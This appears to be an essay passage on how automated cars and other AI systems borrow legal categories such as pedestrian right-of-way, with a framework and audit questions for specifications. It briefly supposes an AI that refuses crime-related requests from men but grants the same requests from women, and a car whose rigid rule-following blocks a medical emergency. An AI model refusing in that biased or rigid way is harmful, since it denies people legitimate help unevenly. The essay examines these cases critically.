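If automated cars slow down but human-driven cars don't, some passengers may go back to human drivers. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that exploitation of robotaxis will slow their spread and leave cities less safe. According to Waymo's figures, its cars had 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had an estimated 93. A pedestrian-priority rule that halved the 7 would lose its whole safety benefit if longer trips sent just 4% of Waymo's miles back to human drivers.

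This is a better argument for a lower speed limit for every car than for letting robotaxis pass people at full speed. Under a general limit, human drivers lose the advantage of going faster, and the drivers who hurt the most pedestrians have to slow down too.

On busy shopping streets, a city could go further and give the roadway to pedestrians, with pick-ups and drop-offs at the edges, as Millard-Ball suggests. That wouldn't work on a 45 mph arterial that carries traffic across the city. Closely spaced signalised crossings there would spare people the mile-long detour and stop human-driven cars as well as automated ones.

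## What AI specifications take over from legal categories

What a car's software has taken from traffic law is much harder to see than a new crossing or a lower speed limit, because one rule can affect several parts of the software in different ways. According to the fourth premise, rules become harder to see and change when they are built into machines. Other AI systems also borrow from law, and experience with them helps to test that claim.

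### Four uses of a legal category

A legal category can constrain what an AI system does. OpenAI's published specification for its models requires them to comply with applicable laws, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). They give the example of a coding agent that must respect copyright when it builds a website, so it might check each picture's licence before using it. The duty to yield at a crosswalk constrains an automated car in the same way.

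A legal category can also serve as an assumption about what others will do. When two motor vessels are on crossing courses, the 1972 international collision regulations require one to give way and the other to keep its course and speed. Software that steers the second ship by these rules starts by assuming that the first will give way. But under Rule 17, the second ship may manoeuvre as soon as the first is plainly failing to give way, and must do so once the first can no longer prevent a collision by its own action alone. A car that passes the kerb at full speed because pedestrians have to wait similarly relies on them to do so. But a child at the kerb may never have heard of right of way, whereas ships' officers study the collision regulations for their licences.

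A legal category, such as arrest, can become a label in training data. The risk scores that some American courts consult usually predict whether a person will be arrested again, because nobody has a record of every crime. Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the effect in 2016 by running a published algorithm that predicts where crime will happen on the drug crimes police had recorded in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates put drug use at similar levels in both groups. A model that learned from New York's 2023 jaywalking summonses would similarly rate Black and Latino residents as roughly nine times as likely to jaywalk as everyone else, although almost everybody in the city jaywalks.

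Finally, liability can turn a legal category into a financial cost. Some developers, including Microsoft, have promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims over their AI systems' output. Each infringement may cost the developer money, so it has a reason to prevent them even if nothing in its software mentions copyright. Insurance can weaken that incentive. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports the sceptics' argument that liability makes insured companies safer only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. In cybersecurity, insurers seem to have done little to improve their customers' practices. Comparative negligence also reduces the damages owed to a pedestrian hit mid-block, before any insurer is involved.

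One system can use a category in several of these ways, and a defensible use can lead to a worse one. Lawfare describes an AI system that refuses to help with crimes and has learned in training that men commit more violent crime than women. It might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman. Refusing to help with crime is reasonable, but here the system applies that rule using a generalization about the requester's sex.

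### The case for borrowing from law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that law is a more legitimate source of rules for AI systems than the values of the people who build them. Their proposal concerns AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want the law to require agents that refuse illegal orders and illegal methods.

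They illustrate the alternative with a Google image generator from early 2024. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and it portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Many critics concluded that Google's employees were building their own politics into the product. Laws, by contrast, come from elected bodies, and independent courts can review them. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, and there are established ways to settle disputes about what it means. Kolt and colleagues add that legislatures can revise the law, which changes what a law-following system should aim for without any company having to agree. Engineers still have to update the system when the law changes.

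Nay (2022) made an earlier version of this case in *Law Informs Code*. He calls law "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed", in a sentence that O'Keefe and colleagues quote. He concedes in the same sentence that law reflects the "path-dependent structure of political power" in a society, which fairly describes how Los Angeles got its crossing ordinance.

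O'Keefe wrote in the comments on an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, that he wanted AI to follow only some defined set of laws, not all of them. He also thought that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it. A commenter accepted that the narrower aim avoided some problems but thought it redundant, because an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The 2025 article gives "core parts of constitutional and criminal law" as examples of what belongs in the set, and the rules about crossing the road are far from that core.

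This argument fails to justify drivers' priority for a more basic reason. It supports using law as a constraint on the car, but the duty to yield mid-block binds only the pedestrian, so the car can use it only to assume that she will yield. A legislature that told pedestrians to wait did not decide how fast a machine may drive past them, so a maker that chooses 30 miles per hour cannot claim the legislature's authority for that speed.

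A right-of-way rule would be useless if drivers could never rely on others to obey it. But due care limits how far they may do so, and the car's maker still has to decide where that limit lies.

### What categories leave out

Research on classification explains why it matters who chooses the categories. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied systems ranging from international lists of diseases to racial classification under apartheid. They write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another" (excerpted in Morville's notes on the book). They consider this inescapable, but still an ethical choice.

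Their study of nursing describes how a standard list of nursing tasks let nurses show administrators work that had gone unrecorded, but also gave administrators a new way to control that work. The category "crossing outside a crosswalk" similarly has a benefit and a drawback. It makes clear who should wait, but it groups a person ten metres from a crosswalk with someone half a mile from one.

Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* argues that the design of a technology can settle a political dispute. In his best-known example, the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the parkways of Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black people. Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that the law already barred buses from those parkways. If so, the bridges made little difference at the time, but they would still have blocked buses if the government had later repealed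 the ban.

Software is much easier to alter than a bridge, so the bridge example is weak support for the claim that machines entrench rules. Another of Winner's cases fits automated cars better. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The state had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anybody had plotted against small farmers. The engineers pursued efficiency in an industry where large growers already had the advantage, and the machine increased that advantage. Similarly, engineers can train a car to expect pedestrians to wait without wishing them any harm.

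*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a related criticism of researchers who try to make machine learning fair. Abstraction, or leaving out detail to make a problem manageable, can remove the social facts on which fairness depends. The paper names five traps, and each has an equivalent in how automated cars deal with pedestrians.

| Trap | The mistake | At the kerb |
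|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the result | Testing whether the car yields, but ignoring the human driver in the next lane |
| Portability | Reusing a design in a place it doesn't suit | Taking American assumptions about crossing to Britain |
| Formalism | Treating a disputed idea as if a formula could settle it | Reducing due care to a distance |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people change once the machine arrives | Assuming that pedestrians will go on waiting for cars that yield |
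| Solutionism | Using technology where something else would work better | Refining the software when the street needs a signal |

Engineers can reply that they couldn't build anything without abstraction. De Troya and colleagues (2025), who share the concern about lost nuance, call abstraction a general principle of software development because it divides complex problems into manageable ones. Supporters of law-following AI can add that a company's own categories leave out just as much, and that nobody elected the people who wrote them. A person who fits a legal category badly can at least argue about it in court.

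Critics can answer that a court rules only after the car has acted. A jury may decide that a careful driver would have slowed for a woman at the kerb, but by then the car has hit her. Kolt and colleagues accept that some laws reflect or amplify existing inequalities, but warn that an AI that chose which laws to follow would undermine the equal application of law. They suggest international human rights as one possible guide, though human rights treaties don't determine whether a car or a pedestrian goes first in the middle of a block.

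Both sides have a point, but the critics' point is more serious for crossing rules. Exceptions, officers who overlook violations and juries that hear excuses do much to make a legal category tolerable, but they lie outside the category, so a specification can copy it without them.

### What changes when a machine applies the rule

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that machines in working order are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes him to introduce the question of why AI agents should obey the law. If he was right, automating a rule also changes it. Critics expect that people will lose discretion, a whole fleet will apply one reading of the rule, developers' choices will be hidden in software parameters, and the law will change to fit the machines' technical requirements.

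The concern about losing discretion has some support outside driving. Lawfare notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, and that automation can lead to stricter enforcement than legislators intended. In January 2022, for example, a Munich court awarded a man €100 because a website had passed his internet address to Google when it loaded a font. Other people then used software to find websites that did the same, and demanded money from their owners on a large scale. Perfect obedience can also cause trouble, as in Kolt and colleagues' example of an automated car that would refuse to break the speed limit in a medical emergency.

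But drivers don't use their discretion fairly. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Tara Goddard and colleagues in which Black and white men tried to use a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. The Black men waited about a third longer, and about twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. Another study they cite found that drivers of expensive cars were less likely to give way. An automated fleet that detected everyone equally well and yielded to everyone would remove these differences. Equal treatment isn't enough, though, because a fleet that yielded to nobody mid-block would also remove them. Makers also still have discretion, since they can have their cars give up priority, but they exercise it months before the encounter, without seeing who is at the kerb.

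A simple calculation shows what a fleet changes. Suppose a tenth of human drivers stop for people at one mid-block spot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the next 20 will stop is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If all 20 cars run the same software and it treats every pass alike, either the first car stops or none does. Waymo's school-bus violations are evidence of shared errors, because similar failures recurred in Texas and continued after a recall. There is less evidence that software will eliminate local rules, as Tennant and colleagues fear. A digital map can hold a different rule for every street, and software could switch from New York's law to New Jersey's more reliably than most commuters do.

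Programmers make legal choices even when a rule sets a numerical limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers a record of one car's speed on an hour-long commute and the speed limits, and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, but a program could also issue one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide how far above the limit was too far, and when one offence ended and the next began. Police officers and courts normally settle such questions, and a driver can ask an officer to explain the decision.

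Due care is much less specific than a speed limit, so a developer might ask a language model what a reasonable driver would do. Research summarised by Lawfare examined how people judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Jurors gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models did the same. The model's answer might therefore reflect little more than local custom.

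A written parameter is easier to inspect and change than the habits of a million drivers. Britain made car makers install seat belts from 1968, but drivers and front-seat passengers did not have to wear them until 1983. Even a clear rule can fail badly to change behaviour. Speeding is still routine in Britain, and Tennant and colleagues cite an estimate that a device that prevented nearly all of it could halve the number of fatal crashes. Tesla, by contrast, needed only a software update to stop its cars from rolling through stop signs.

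This counterclaim is convincing for written numbers that outsiders can read, but weaker for habits that software learned from recorded drives. Outsiders also rarely get access. Kolt and colleagues report that companies do not publish detailed information about the specifications of widely used AI systems or the role of law in their design. For most cars on the road, automation has probably made the crossing rule easier for the maker to change and harder for everyone else to see.

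The evidence that laws will change to suit automated cars comes mainly from what developers say they want. One engineer told Tennant and colleagues that his company's systems "educate people", and asked of its rules, "why wouldn't we change the law to follow these rules?" A 2019 Intel editorial suggested that the principles of RSS might become "a formal, enforceable and binding contract". Some promoters of automated cars have proposed that pedestrians carry radio tags so that sensors can detect them. The interview project included more than 50 people, but the article quotes only three of them on rules, so it can't show how common these ambitions are.

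Industry's influence on technical standards is easier to document. All the listed active voting members of the group behind IEEE 2846 were companies, and a Chinese industry standard borrows definitions from RSS. Kolt and colleagues warn of "legal endogeneity", in which the people a law is meant to control end up controlling it. Motordom's part in the Los Angeles ordinance is an early example. So far, though, changes to crossing law have mostly favoured pedestrians. California and New York relaxed the crossing offence while robotaxis were spreading, and Britain strengthened pedestrians' position at junctions. Automation could make the British advice more binding if the final safety principles require software to follow the Highway Code.

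### Questions for an auditor

Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to the specifications companies actually use, with trade secrets removed if necessary. They also want companies to disclose legal design choices, such as which jurisdiction's law a system follows. An auditor with that access could ask the following questions about any borrowed category. The answers below apply to section 11-503 of the model code, which requires a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles.

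| Question | Answer for the mid-block rule |
|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | The pedestrian, so it cannot be a constraint on the car |
| How does the system use it? | Possibly as an assumption that she will wait, a label in crash data, or a discount on damages |
| Which version does it use? | It depends on the place and date: New York kept the duty in 2025 but stopped treating a failure to yield as a violation |
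| What limits the rule elsewhere in the law? | Due care overrides it, and drivers must yield to a blind pedestrian with a white cane |
| Which different people does it put together? | Among others, a child, a drunk adult and someone half a mile from a crosswalk |
| Which numbers did developers add? | The chance that she steps out, how fast she might move and how fast the car may pass her |
| Who is safer under a stated alternative? | Unknown until someone tests the same car under pedestrian priority |
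| Who can change it, and who can check? | The maker can do both; a city can observe the cars but usually can't see the setting |

The exception for blind pedestrians is a good first test. If a specification included section 11-503 but not the white-cane rule, the car would be programmed as if a blind woman at the kerb had to wait, when the law requires the car to yield. An auditor could place a dummy at the kerb with a cane and then without one. If the car passed at full speed both times, either its sensors had missed the cane or nobody had included the exception. A car that slowed for everyone at the kerb would protect blind pedestrians even if it never recognised a cane.

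The auditor could also use the earlier retraining test to measure how much the category itself affects the car's speed. Suppose the car passes a person waiting at a painted crosswalk at 20 miles per hour and the same person mid-block at 29. Suppose also that retraining the software with simulated people who step out equally often in both places shrinks the gap from 9 miles per hour to 4. About 5 miles per hour of the gap then came from a forecast of what pedestrians do, which the maker can defend or correct with data. The remaining 4 come from treating people differently because of where they stand. To defend that difference, the maker would have to explain why a person who is just as likely to step out should get less protection mid-block.
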